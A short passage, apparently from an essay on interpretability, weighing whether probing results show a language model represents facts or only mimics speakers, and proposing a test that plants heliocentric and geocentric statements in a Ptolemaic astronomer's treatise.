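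A sceptic could accept all the probing results and still argue that the model has only learned what different speakers would say, and that people who know the facts have picked out the speaker who agrees with them. This would still be a considerable achievement for a model trained on text, because it must represent the reliable speaker's view before anyone can pick it out. But it would not show that the model favours that view because anyone checked it.

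A version of the shared-prompt test for base models would help settle the matter. Researchers could train a probe on undisputed facts, including true statements in passages that make the false ones more likely. They could then insert "The Earth travels round the Sun" and "The Sun travels round the Earth" into a treatise by a Ptolemaic astronomer. If the probe still ranked the first statement higher, the base model would be representing the facts separately from the views of the author it was imitating, though perhaps only as a typical modern textbook presents them.
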